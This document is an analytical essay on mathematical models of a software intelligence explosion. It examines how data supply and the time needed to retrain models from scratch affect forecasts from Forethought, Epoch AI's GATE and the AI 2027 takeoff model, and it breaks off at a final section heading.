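# Retraining time and self-generated data in models of a software intelligence explosion

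## What the software feedback loop is and what each new AI model needs

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly constant. The driver is a feedback loop in which better AI does more and better AI research, which in turn yields better AI. Nobody has yet observed such an explosion. The debate over whether one is possible relies largely on mathematical models, many of them from 2025 and 2026. Most of these mathematical models only lightly address the data and time needed to train each new AI model.

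The idea dates back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a fair guess at today's systems, but he did not try to guess what principles its successors would devise. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out what Good left implicit, that the process repeats, with one system building a second, the second building a third, and so on. An explosion also requires each machine to arrive sooner than the last, but Good's argument only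 gives a reason to expect each to be better.

AI can also improve because companies buy more and better chips, which AI can help to design. That feedback loop is slow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately. The stock of chips would probably keep growing during a software intelligence explosion, but modellers hold it constant to find out what software could do alone.

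"Software" here means every source of AI progress other than additional computing power: algorithms, data, fine-tuning, the tools built around a model, and techniques a model uses while working on an answer. This definition comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that has produced several of these models. Software progress is improvement from any of these sources. Effective compute is the computing power used multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the calculations, effective compute doubles without any additional chips.

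### Once around the loop

Each cycle of the loop begins when a person or an AI system finds a possible improvement, perhaps a new learning algorithm or a better way of filtering text. Most ideas fail, so researchers have to test them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* lists the steps between an idea and its use: researchers devise tests, build systems that run experiments at scale, look for bugs and safety problems, and incorporate the changes that worked into a model's training. A problem at any step can delay the rest.

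Training needs data. Developers collect it, clean it, remove duplicates and put it into a form that a model can learn from. Much of it comes from the internet, but a growing part is synthetic, meaning produced by a computer program. Synthetic data is self-generated when that program is an AI system, and it includes the AI's own attempts at tasks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, divides training into stages. Pre-training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjusts the connections inside its neural network to correct its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training trains the base model further, for instance by fine-tuning it on a narrower set of examples. It also includes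 reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can depend on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on a verifier, a test or program that scores an output without needing a worked answer from a human. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

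The new model can then join the research. Running a finished model is called inference, and each running copy can do a researcher's work if the model is good enough. Chan and colleagues estimate how many such researchers one company could have. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about ten times in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computation to run than today's systems. Better software can raise the number of researchers without more chips, because a new model that does the same work with half the computation lets the same chips run twice as many copies.

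Some improvements don't require training a new model from scratch. Better prompts and tools help the existing model immediately, and fine-tuning can update a model without repeating its pre-training. But a new architecture or a better pre-training method adds nothing to the AI workforce until someone has trained a model with it. In the debate about the software feedback loop, "retraining" means training a new model from scratch so that it benefits from the improved software.

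Humans still do part of the work. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. At OpenAI, AI agents log 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, Help Net Security reports, though as recently as June 2026 their effort was still below the human total. These figures measure activity, which can double without progress doubling, but they show that the loop has begun to close. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the aim of closing it further by building an automated AI researcher.

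Most models of the explosion start at full automation, when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Some papers call such a system ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation).

### The growth law

Modellers use an equation from the economics of innovation to work out whether the feedback loop would speed up or slow down if AI did all the research.

Let S be the level of software. Forethought defines a doubling of S as any improvement as useful to AI research as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. This unit is convenient but hard to measure. Chan and colleagues find it unclear how to weigh a cheaper model against a more capable one. Ord remarks that if S counts only efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labour but not of intelligence.

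Research needs two inputs, labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C). Forethought combines them, leaving out constants, as

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

where α is the weight of labour. Software then improves at the rate

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

The constant is a. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work or waiting for one another, so that doubling the effort at one time gives less than twice the progress. The exponent β accounts for discoveries getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. Two further assumptions close the loop, namely that C stays fixed and that L is proportional to S, because all the researchers are now AI systems. Substituting these into the equation and dividing by S gives a software growth rate equal to a constant times S^(λα−β).

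Neither λ nor β is easy to observe directly, so Forethought rewrites the exponent with two quantities that are easier to interpret, p = λα and r = λα/β. The law becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(p − p/r)

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The parameter p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel research labour suddenly doubles. If p is 0.3, Forethought's middle value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as fast.

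When software doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. But the remaining discoveries are harder, which divides the pace by 2^(p/r). Progress accelerates if the first effect is larger. The example below assumes that p is 0.3 and that the first doubling takes 100 days, a round number chosen for illustration.

| r | Larger workforce multiplies pace by | Harder discoveries divide pace by | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling |
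|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 105 days | 168 days |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.18 | 96 days | 66 days |

When r is 0.8, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes about 5 per cent longer than the one before. When r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. When r is 1.25, each doubling takes about 4 per cent less time than the one before. These shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, so S reaches infinity after about 2,450 days, a little under seven years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Some limit on software would stop it first, and Forethought includes one in its model by letting r fall as software approaches a ceiling.

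So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how sharply it speeds up also depends on p, and published values for p differ a great deal. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Their version of the law has no term for experiments, so λ takes the place of p and r is about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. With the same r but a p of 0.3, each doubling would take 94 per cent as long as the last, so progress would accelerate far more gently.

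There is reason to be cautious about the faster figure. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, but λ cannot exceed 1 in the standard version of the law, as Ord presents it. The estimates of r are also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of the three subfields the 90 per cent range extends below 1, where progress would slow down. All the estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast. Chan and colleagues note that some of the gains credited to research may have depended on that growth. If so, r would be lower once the hardware stopped growing.

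### Where the data and the training time went

Chan and colleagues leave data bottlenecks out of their calculation, and the growth law above has no separate term for data. Data is part of S, so gains from better training examples and from better algorithms look the same in the equation. The estimates of r include past gains of both kinds, and the law projects them forward together.

The amount of data may not be a serious problem. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) observes that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data, so the loop need not use ever more data. It is harder to see where good data for the successor model will come from. Until now, developers have relied heavily on what humans wrote, demonstrated or built. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will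 grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts may also struggle to produce useful demonstrations for an AI that is better at the task than they are.

The other omission is in the assumption that L is proportional to S. Under this assumption, research labour doubles as soon as software does, but a better training method doesn't improve AI researchers until a new model has been trained with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows this in a diagram of the loop, which adds the step "retrain AI" to the basic model's single step, "improve AI software". Training runs for leading models can now take three months or more. In the example with r at 1.25, the fourth doubling of software takes only 88 days, and every later one takes less. The speed of the loop therefore also depends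 on how long the successor's training takes and whether that time can shrink as quickly as the law requires.

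## Where data enters the 2025 models of a software intelligence explosion

Forethought turned the growth law into a forecast in August 2025 by putting numbers into it. Data enters the forecast through the definition of software and the estimate of how far software can improve, but a shortage of data cannot slow the simulated explosion in either place.

### The baseline forecast

The simulation begins when an AI company puts ASARA to work on its own research. Forethought assumes that 30 AI systems of equal ability replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. It also assumes that the company's computing power stays fixed from then on, that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check their safety or assess the legal risk, and that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI's abilities as much as it has in recent years.

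Labour and computing power for experiments carry equal weight in the forecast (α = 0.5 in the growth law). The elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so more of one can always make up for less of the other. A company short of chips would still gain from extra AI researchers, though each addition would help less than the one before. Sceptics doubt this because, past some point, the researchers might do little except wait for experiments to finish.

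Four numbers then determine the result.

| Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is the pace of software progress just after full automation divided by its pace from 2020 to 2024. Five AI researchers surveyed expected ASARA to make overall AI progress about 5 times as fast, on average. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so it takes this to mean a tenfold speed-up for software alone. The growth law gives a speed-up of 15, because thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 30^0.3, or 2.8. The forecast uses a lower middle value, 8, partly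 because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy discoveries.

The middle value of r comes from a longer chain of judgements. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Forethought doubles this figure to 2.8, because a more efficient training method also makes a more capable model possible, and raises it to 4 to include post-training. It then lowers the figure to 3 to account for experiment compute that no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger hardware on which to find new easy gains, and to 1.2 to account for returns that worsen as software approaches its limits. The result is close enough to 1 that small changes matter. If the first adjustment were 1.6 instead of 2, the chain would end at about 0.96, and progress would slow down from the start.

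The distance to the limits sets a ceiling on software. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. From a starting value of 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of those doublings, or a little under two orders of magnitude. Software progress then begins to slow, though it can stay faster than today's for a long time. The middle value of p, 0.3, is based on a λ of 0.6, for which Forethought knows of no good evidence.

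Forethought drew values at random from these ranges and ran the simulation for each draw. It assumed that software has recently doubled every three months, so with a speed-up of 8 the first doubling takes about 11 days. The simulations gave a probability of about 60 per cent that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 40 per cent that they would fit into four months. For ten years of progress, the probabilities were about 20 and 10 per cent. These probabilities hardly change in a variant that allows for retraining.

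Much of the 60 per cent comes from the initial speed-up alone. Because software accounts for half of progress, three years of AI progress in one year requires six years of software progress in that year. A sixfold speed-up that lasts a year is enough, without any further acceleration, and about 60 per cent of the random draws for the initial speed-up are above six. The match is partly coincidence, since low values of r make some runs that start above six fall short, while high values let some that start below six succeed. But it suggests that the three-year result depends less on the feedback loop than on the speed-up when ASARA first arrives. Ten years of AI progress in one year is harder to reach, but Forethought's account treats it as plausible if the limits are more than ten orders of magnitude away and r stays favourable until software is close to them.

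### What the forecast takes for granted about data

Forethought counts data as part of S but does not model how AI systems would produce synthetic data or how much of the progress would come from it. It suggests treating synthetic data as another technique for improving capabilities with the same computing power.

Data has a much larger role in the estimate of the ceiling. To find how far software could improve, Forethought first compares ASARA's training with human learning and then asks how far human learning falls short of the best possible. Several of the shortfalls concern data:

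- The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. A well-proportioned language model trains on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that play the part of synapses). Curing the brain's shortage might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000.
- Even an expert in machine learning spends only a small part of life learning things relevant to AI research. Removing the rest might give a factor of 3 to 10.
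- Better teaching material, including demonstrations of superhuman performance, might give a factor of 3 to 300.

Multiplied together, these gains come to between about two and eight and a half factors of ten. All the possible gains over the brain, including better learning algorithms and better coordination, come to between four and 14 factors of ten, though Forethought cuts the top to 10 to avoid double counting. So about half or more of the room for improvement beyond human learning comes from better or more plentiful data. Someone has to produce that data, but the simulation treats the software doublings that depend on it as no harder to achieve than any others.

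Because r includes past gains from data, a forecast that projects r forward assumes that AI researchers can keep supplying data that meets models' needs as well as human researchers' data did. A more efficient learner may need less data than its predecessor, but that data has to teach it to do things its predecessor could not.

A modest failure of this assumption would be enough to change the forecast. If better data supplied one sixth of past software doublings, and data stopped improving at full automation while algorithms kept improving as before, r would fall from 1.2 to 1 and progress would not accelerate. Data's true share is uncertain, and r could fall by more than that share if some new algorithms are useful only with new data to train on.

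Forethought acknowledges part of the problem, calling the assumption that capabilities will keep rising with effective compute "arguably" aggressive because developers may have to spend significant computing power on generating good data, which they did not need to do in the past. The growth law includes computing power for experiments but not for generating data. Forethought adds that the assumption could also be too cautious if new architectures use computing power better than old ones.

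When the forecast came out, critics put the objection more bluntly. They argued that much recent progress came from building models large enough to use text that already existed, and that no number of automated researchers could find another body of text like the internet. One of the forecast's authors agreed that data was among its biggest weaknesses. AI systems would have to do what human researchers do now: look for untapped sources, build virtual environments, and work through tasks to produce examples for fine-tuning. But internet text is a poor way to teach many important skills, and with abundant labour AI systems could write material aimed at the skills that most need improving. That is plausible, but it does not establish the value of r.

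### How wide should the ranges be?

Other critics thought the ranges were far too narrow for the evidence behind them. They saw no reason why better teaching material should be worth at most a factor of 300, rather than 3,000 or three million, since known physical limits barely constrain the value. They also worried that equations and thousands of words of estimation would lead casual readers to mistake guesses for measurements. The reply was that the upper limits came from asking informed people what they thought possible, that such guesses still carry some information, and that an explicit model lets anyone substitute different numbers. The paper states that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted".

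The forecast allows at most 10 factors of ten between human learning and the limits, which is a guess. Raising that maximum to 16 barely changed the chance of three years' progress in one year, but it raised the chance of ten years' progress in one by roughly ten percentage points.

A wider range of this kind allows for more improvement before the ceiling, much of which would come from better data that AI would have to create. It does not represent a shortage of data. That would call for a lower r, a nearer ceiling, or a separate term for data that can limit progress from the other inputs.

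### Data in other models

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers more ground, since it simulates investment, chip production and the automation of work across the whole economy. Its equation for software belongs to the same family as the growth law:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here I is spending on software research, θ is a constant, and φ measures whether discoveries get harder or easier to find. The range of work AI can do depends on the effective compute behind the largest training run, with some adjustment for extra computation when the AI is in use. The model treats training as continuous, so improvements never have to wait for a new run. Epoch AI defends this simplification by arguing that training budgets grow so fast that the most recent additions make up most of the total.

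GATE has no term for data. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation and warns that it could make the predicted dates of automation too early, especially for tasks that require physical experiments. It suggests adding data as a complementary input, meaning that computing power could not fully make up for a lack of data. Epoch AI is mainly interested in the period before AI reaches human-level performance, when developers might run out of public text. Forethought's simulation starts roughly where that period ends, and by then a company would also need to know whether AI can replace the human-produced material the company used to depend on.

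Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) wrote *Takeoff Forecast* to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated within a few years. They estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed stock of hardware, then how much AI would speed up that work. The table gives their median figures.

| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Time with AI |
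|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Software means algorithms and data here too, but data gets more attention in the first step than anywhere in the other two models. Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the step takes no time. They see a 55 per cent chance that its training environments failed to teach it the missing skills. Developers would then have to build new environments, perhaps with tasks such as replicating a paper or predicting the result of an experiment. Correct answers for such tasks are hard to obtain, which they say could be a "huge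 conceptual blocker". The remaining 30 per cent covers cases that need a scientific advance, for example because the AI learns too inefficiently from data or cannot learn without correct answers. The four-year estimate applies only to cases in which the step takes any time.

The forecast allows for trouble with data by adding years of human work, then divides all of those years by the same speed-up. That is reasonable if the trouble is programming new environments, which AI coders could do quickly, but less so if the company has to wait for answers from people or the physical world. If one of the four years were waiting time that AI could not shorten, the first step would take more than a year instead of about four months.

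The second step no longer includes data. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that ten years' worth of research effort produces an AI as good as a median researcher at the company, and that another five years' worth produces one as good as the best. That raises total effort by half. The next gap is twice as large on their scale, so total effort must rise by half twice more, from 15 years' worth to about 34. The difference is the 19 years in the table. This treats the move beyond the best human researcher as more of the same work, although human examples would be hardest to find at that point.

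In December, AI Futures (2025) replaced this forecast with a revised model that puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the predicted gains from AI assistance before that point are smaller. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how the revised model produces an explosion in two phases. First, coding automation speeds up research. Then AI that is superhuman at choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill called research taste, speeds it up further. Both phases are driven by forms of skilled labour rather than by the supply of training data.

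GATE omits data. Forethought, like Kokotajlo and Lifland, includes data in software and assumes that research will keep supplying it. None of the three caps data itself. Forethought's simulation caps software as a whole, and the cap is high because Forethought expects gains from better data.

### Later estimates of r and of the speed-up

Chan and colleagues calculated a tenfold acceleration using estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill give a central range of 1.2 to 1.9 and three 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Forethought's middle value is at the bottom of the central range, and the second interval covers most of the range that Forethought had used.

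Part of the difficulty is measuring research labour. Chan and colleagues explain that Ho and Whitfill count the distinct authors who have published in a subfield. This count omits contributors from neighbouring areas if the subfield is defined too narrowly, and includes people who did not contribute if it is defined too broadly. If the number of authors counted grew at a different rate from the number of people who contributed, the estimate of r will be wrong. Ho and Whitfill consider the data and assumptions in the debate shakier than most people realise, and argue that experiments are the best way to improve on them.

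The historical record also gives little guidance on what would happen if outside data stopped growing. Chan and colleagues' caution about past growth in computing power applies to data as well. If researchers achieved their results partly because they had more text and human demonstrations each year, r would be lower for AI researchers who had to make the equivalent themselves. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how far data limits their progress, since much of the evidence exists only inside those companies.

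METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement so far of how much AI speeds up AI research at a leading company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

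This figure is not directly comparable with Forethought's initial speed-up of 2 to 32, which refers to software alone and to full automation, but a rough conversion is possible. If software supplied half of the earlier pace, as Forethought assumes, and the contribution from computing power did not change, a doubling of the total pace means that software progress tripled. With 80 per cent of the increase due to AI, AI alone sped up software progress by a factor of about 2.6. That is already within Forethought's range, although humans at the company still do part of the research. But METR's estimate falls from 2 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and the same conversion then gives only about 1.6.

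If AI greatly speeds up progress before full automation, Forethought notes, these early systems would use up easy discoveries, leaving fewer for ASARA to find and lowering r. Forethought also ran a version of its model in which the boost from AI builds up gradually over five years. The chance of three years' progress in one year was 59 per cent, about the same as in the baseline, but the chance of ten years' progress in one rose to 32 per cent. Forethought thinks the increase comes from that version's higher starting r and more distant ceiling.

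Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's result as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding is also limited evidence on whether AI can supply its own data in general. As Lorica points out, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where a verifier can turn a model's own attempts into training data. The pace of progress could double on those tasks while good data remained scarce for research tasks that no test can grade.

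## How retraining from scratch changes the speed of the loop

Even a company with all the data it needs must wait for each training run to finish. Forethought concluded in a March 2025 research note that retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress but not stop it. The concern was that if runs took three months and software doubled every few weeks, each new model would be several doublings out of date by the time it was ready, which might keep progress from accelerating further. Forethought's reasoning is that a company can use a gain in training efficiency either to train a more capable model or to finish training sooner.

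### The N + 1 rule

Let N be the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. A small N means rapid acceleration. Forethought's rough middle estimate is 5, though N could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. These figures leave retraining out.

With retraining, the loop has two steps, research and training. To complete the loop in half the time, the company must halve both. Five doublings of software halve the research time, because they improve the AI workforce enough to double the pace of research. But the company has used those doublings to get more capable models from the same amount of computation, so each training run takes as long as before.

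The company therefore needs a sixth doubling. Once its training method is twice as efficient, it can train an equally capable model with half the calculations, which takes half the time on the same chips. Both steps then take half as long, so the pace of the loop doubles after six doublings of software instead of five. In general, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from N to N + 1.

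Forethought estimates that acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer in the middle case. The delay is larger when the explosion is faster. In an aggressive scenario N is 1, so every doubling of software doubles the pace. Retraining raises N to 2, so half of all software progress goes into shortening training runs. Under the growth law, the explosion then takes about 70 per cent longer.

Unless training runs get shorter, they limit how much AI can speed up the loop. Forethought puts the gap between a company's successive leading models at one to two years. Suppose a company spends 12 months on research and then three on training. If AI made the research ten times as fast but training still took three months, the cycle would fall from 15 months to 4.2, and new models would arrive 3.6 times as often. Even if research took no time, they would arrive only five times as often.

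### Deriving the formula

According to the growth law, each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by 2^x, where

x = p(1 − 1/r)

The pace has doubled after 1/x doublings of software, so N = 1/x.

Now suppose the company spends a share f of its software progress on shorter training and the rest on better AI. Each doubling of software then multiplies the pace of research by 2^(x(1−f)) and divides the length of a training run by 2^f. Research and training speed up together if

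f = x(1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = x/(1 + x) = 1/(N + 1)

Each doubling of software now multiplies the pace of the loop by 2^f instead of 2^x, so the pace doubles after N + 1 doublings. The table applies the formula to three cases. Its last column assumes that r stays constant and that the first doubling takes equally long with and without retraining.

| p | r | N without retraining | N with retraining | Share of software progress spent on shorter runs | Extra time until software reaches infinity |
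|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 20 | 21 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 15% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 30% | 37% |

The top row uses the middle values from Forethought's August 2025 forecast. Acceleration in that row is so gentle that one extra doubling in 21 makes little difference. The bottom row uses the highest values of p and r in the forecast's ranges, and even then the delay is little more than a third.

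The estimate that N is about 5 comes from the middle row. Forethought chose an r of 2.5 because it considered this close to the median among cases where progress accelerates. But with the forecast's own range for r, that median is about 1.9, which makes N about 7. Retraining would then have a slightly smaller effect than the 20 per cent figure suggests.

Retraining from scratch would matter more on the estimates Chan and colleagues used, which imply an N of about 2.6. Retraining raises N to 3.6, so their tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of about 17.

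The August paper's derivation has a sign error. The code tracks the time each doubling takes rather than the pace of progress, so its exponent is p(1/r − 1), or −x. This is negative whenever progress accelerates, but the paper sets it equal to 1/N and treats it as positive. Taken literally, the next line would turn N into N − 1, and having to retrain would speed up the explosion. The error doesn't change the result, because the final formula divides by one plus the absolute value of the exponent. That formula also has λ in place of p, which is probably a misprint and would affect the results only if the code contained it too.

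### Why the forecast hardly changes

Forethought reran its simulation with the new exponent. The table gives the chance of each amount of AI progress happening within each period.

| AI progress | Period | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 14% |

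Retraining is an obstacle, so it is odd that including it makes rapid progress slightly more likely. Chance probably explains some of this, because the simulation draws its parameters at random. The paper's main results put the same baseline at 57 and 18 per cent for the one-year periods, so a difference of one point is not meaningful. There are also good reasons to expect the effect to be small.

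The rule also works in reverse when progress slows down. A company whose research takes twice as long can also let its training runs take twice as long, which doubles the computation that goes into each model. The extra computation makes up for part of the slowdown, so the pace halves after N + 1 doublings of software instead of N.

Slowdowns take up most of the simulation. In about 40 per cent of the random draws, r is below 1 from the start, and in the rest it falls below 1 later, as software approaches its ceiling. With the middle values, and counting 11 factors of ten as about 37 doublings, the pace peaks about 12 per cent above its starting level. Retraining lowers that peak slightly, to about 11 per cent, but has a larger effect on the later slowdown. When r has fallen to 0.4, each doubling takes 24 per cent longer than the one before with retraining, compared with 37 per cent without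 it.

The other reason is that Forethought had already allowed for training time in its estimate of the initial speed-up, so the variant covers only the further shortening that later acceleration requires. If runs had shortened in proportion to the initial speed-up, three-month runs would have shrunk to about 11 days before the simulation began for a speed-up of 8, and to less than three days for a speed-up of 32.

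The retraining variant is a weak test of the objection because it assumes the same initial speed-up, which accounts for much of the forecast's chance of three years of progress in one year. Someone who doubts that a company could train frontier models in 11 days should doubt the starting speed, which the N + 1 rule does not change.

### A simulation that starts with a 100-day run

The March note also includes a spreadsheet simulation in which the runs have not become shorter in advance. The delays are much longer.

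In the model, a company has just used 10^29 calculations over 100 days to train an AI that can do all the company's research. In the version with retraining, the company then uses half the computing power of the same chips to find better algorithms and half for further training. Without retraining, it uses all of that power to find better algorithms, and each improvement helps the AI researchers immediately. At the start, software doubles in about a month, roughly ten times as fast as when Forethought wrote the note. Both versions run until software reaches infinity.

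Further training adds to a running total of effective calculations, and the productivity of the AI workforce rises in proportion to that total. Algorithms improve along the way, so after 60 days one new calculation does as much as four did at the start. The total still grows slowly at first, because the original 100 days of training make up most of it. The total reaches 1.6 × 10^29 after 60 days, 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 and 1.3 × 10^30 after 200.

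Forethought repeated the simulation with different values of N and with a first run of 30 days instead of 100. The last column below shows how much longer the explosion would take under the N + 1 rule.

| N | First doubling of software, with labour fixed | Months to infinity without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run | Delay under the N + 1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
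| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 | 27 | 16 | 21% |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 | 16 | 10 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 | 10 | not given | 42% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 53% |

Retraining makes the explosion take three to three and a half times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it lasts 30 days.

Forethought attributes the gap between these delays and the 20 per cent figure to the length of the first run. Under the N + 1 rule, runs get shorter as progress speeds up, so once software is improving ten times as fast as before, a run should take nine or ten days, but the simulation starts at that pace with a run of 100 days. Even the 30-day run is about three times as long as the rule implies, which would help explain why the delay is still at least twofold. Forethought considers the simulation more realistic if full automation arrives suddenly,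 and the formula more realistic if it arrives gradually and companies shorten their runs along the way.

Some of the delay may instead come from how the simulation divides the chips. Forethought describes the starting conditions in two ways. In one, software would take 35 days to double in both versions if the AI workforce stayed as it was on the first day. In the other, cumulative research would double in about 30 days with all the computing power but 60 days with half of it. If the spreadsheet uses the 60-day figure, retraining halves the research effort from the first day, which could account for much of the threefold delay.

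An even split may also be unrealistic. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies spend most of their research computing power on producing data and internal research, not on final training runs. A company that did the same would lose less research to retraining, but each run would take longer because it would use a smaller share of the chips.

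Forethought's text also disagrees with its table of running totals. In the text, effective training has more than tripled after 100 days and grown 100-fold after 200, but in the table it has grown only 2.5-fold and 13-fold. The table fits the simulation's set-up better. In the first 60 days, half the chips perform 0.3 × 10^29 calculations. If these count for twice as much as the original ones on average, they bring the total to 1.6 × 10^29, the figure in the table. Readers who rely on the text will think early growth is much faster than it is in the simulation.

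### Adding to a model is not starting again

The bigger problem is that the simulation never trains a model from scratch. The company improves its existing model continuously, so every day of training makes the AI researchers a little better and all the progress from the original run is kept. This assumption suits a better way of filtering data, which a company could use in further training of the same model, but not a new architecture, which may be unable to reuse what the old network has learned.

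Retraining from scratch could delay the first gains considerably. Suppose the company waits 60 days for its training methods to become four times as efficient, then trains a new model on half its chips for 100 days. The new model is trained with 2 × 10^29 effective calculations, twice as many as the original, but it isn't ready until day 160. In the simulation, the running total had passed that level by day 100.

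A company that could move all its chips at once would get the same model sooner. It could spend 30 days on research alone, reach the same fourfold gain in efficiency, and then use every chip for training for 50 days. The model would arrive on day 80, about when the running total reaches that level in the simulation. But research would stop for those 50 days, because the AI researchers need chips to run on. How much starting from scratch slows the loop therefore depends on how a company schedules its chips, and the spreadsheet fixes that schedule in advance.

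Ege Erdil built a version of the simulation in which the company must train each new model from scratch. Forethought mentions this version but does not give its results, and Erdil does not seem to have published it. The results would be an interesting check, especially because Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

The simulation is too pessimistic in another respect, because some improvements need no retraining. Examples are better prompts and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes less compute to run. The version without retraining suits these improvements, but a real company would also make improvements that need retraining. Forethought judges overall that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training a leading model still takes three months when the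 explosion begins. Large gains from post-training and from running models more efficiently could change that, but neither version models these gains alongside retraining.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

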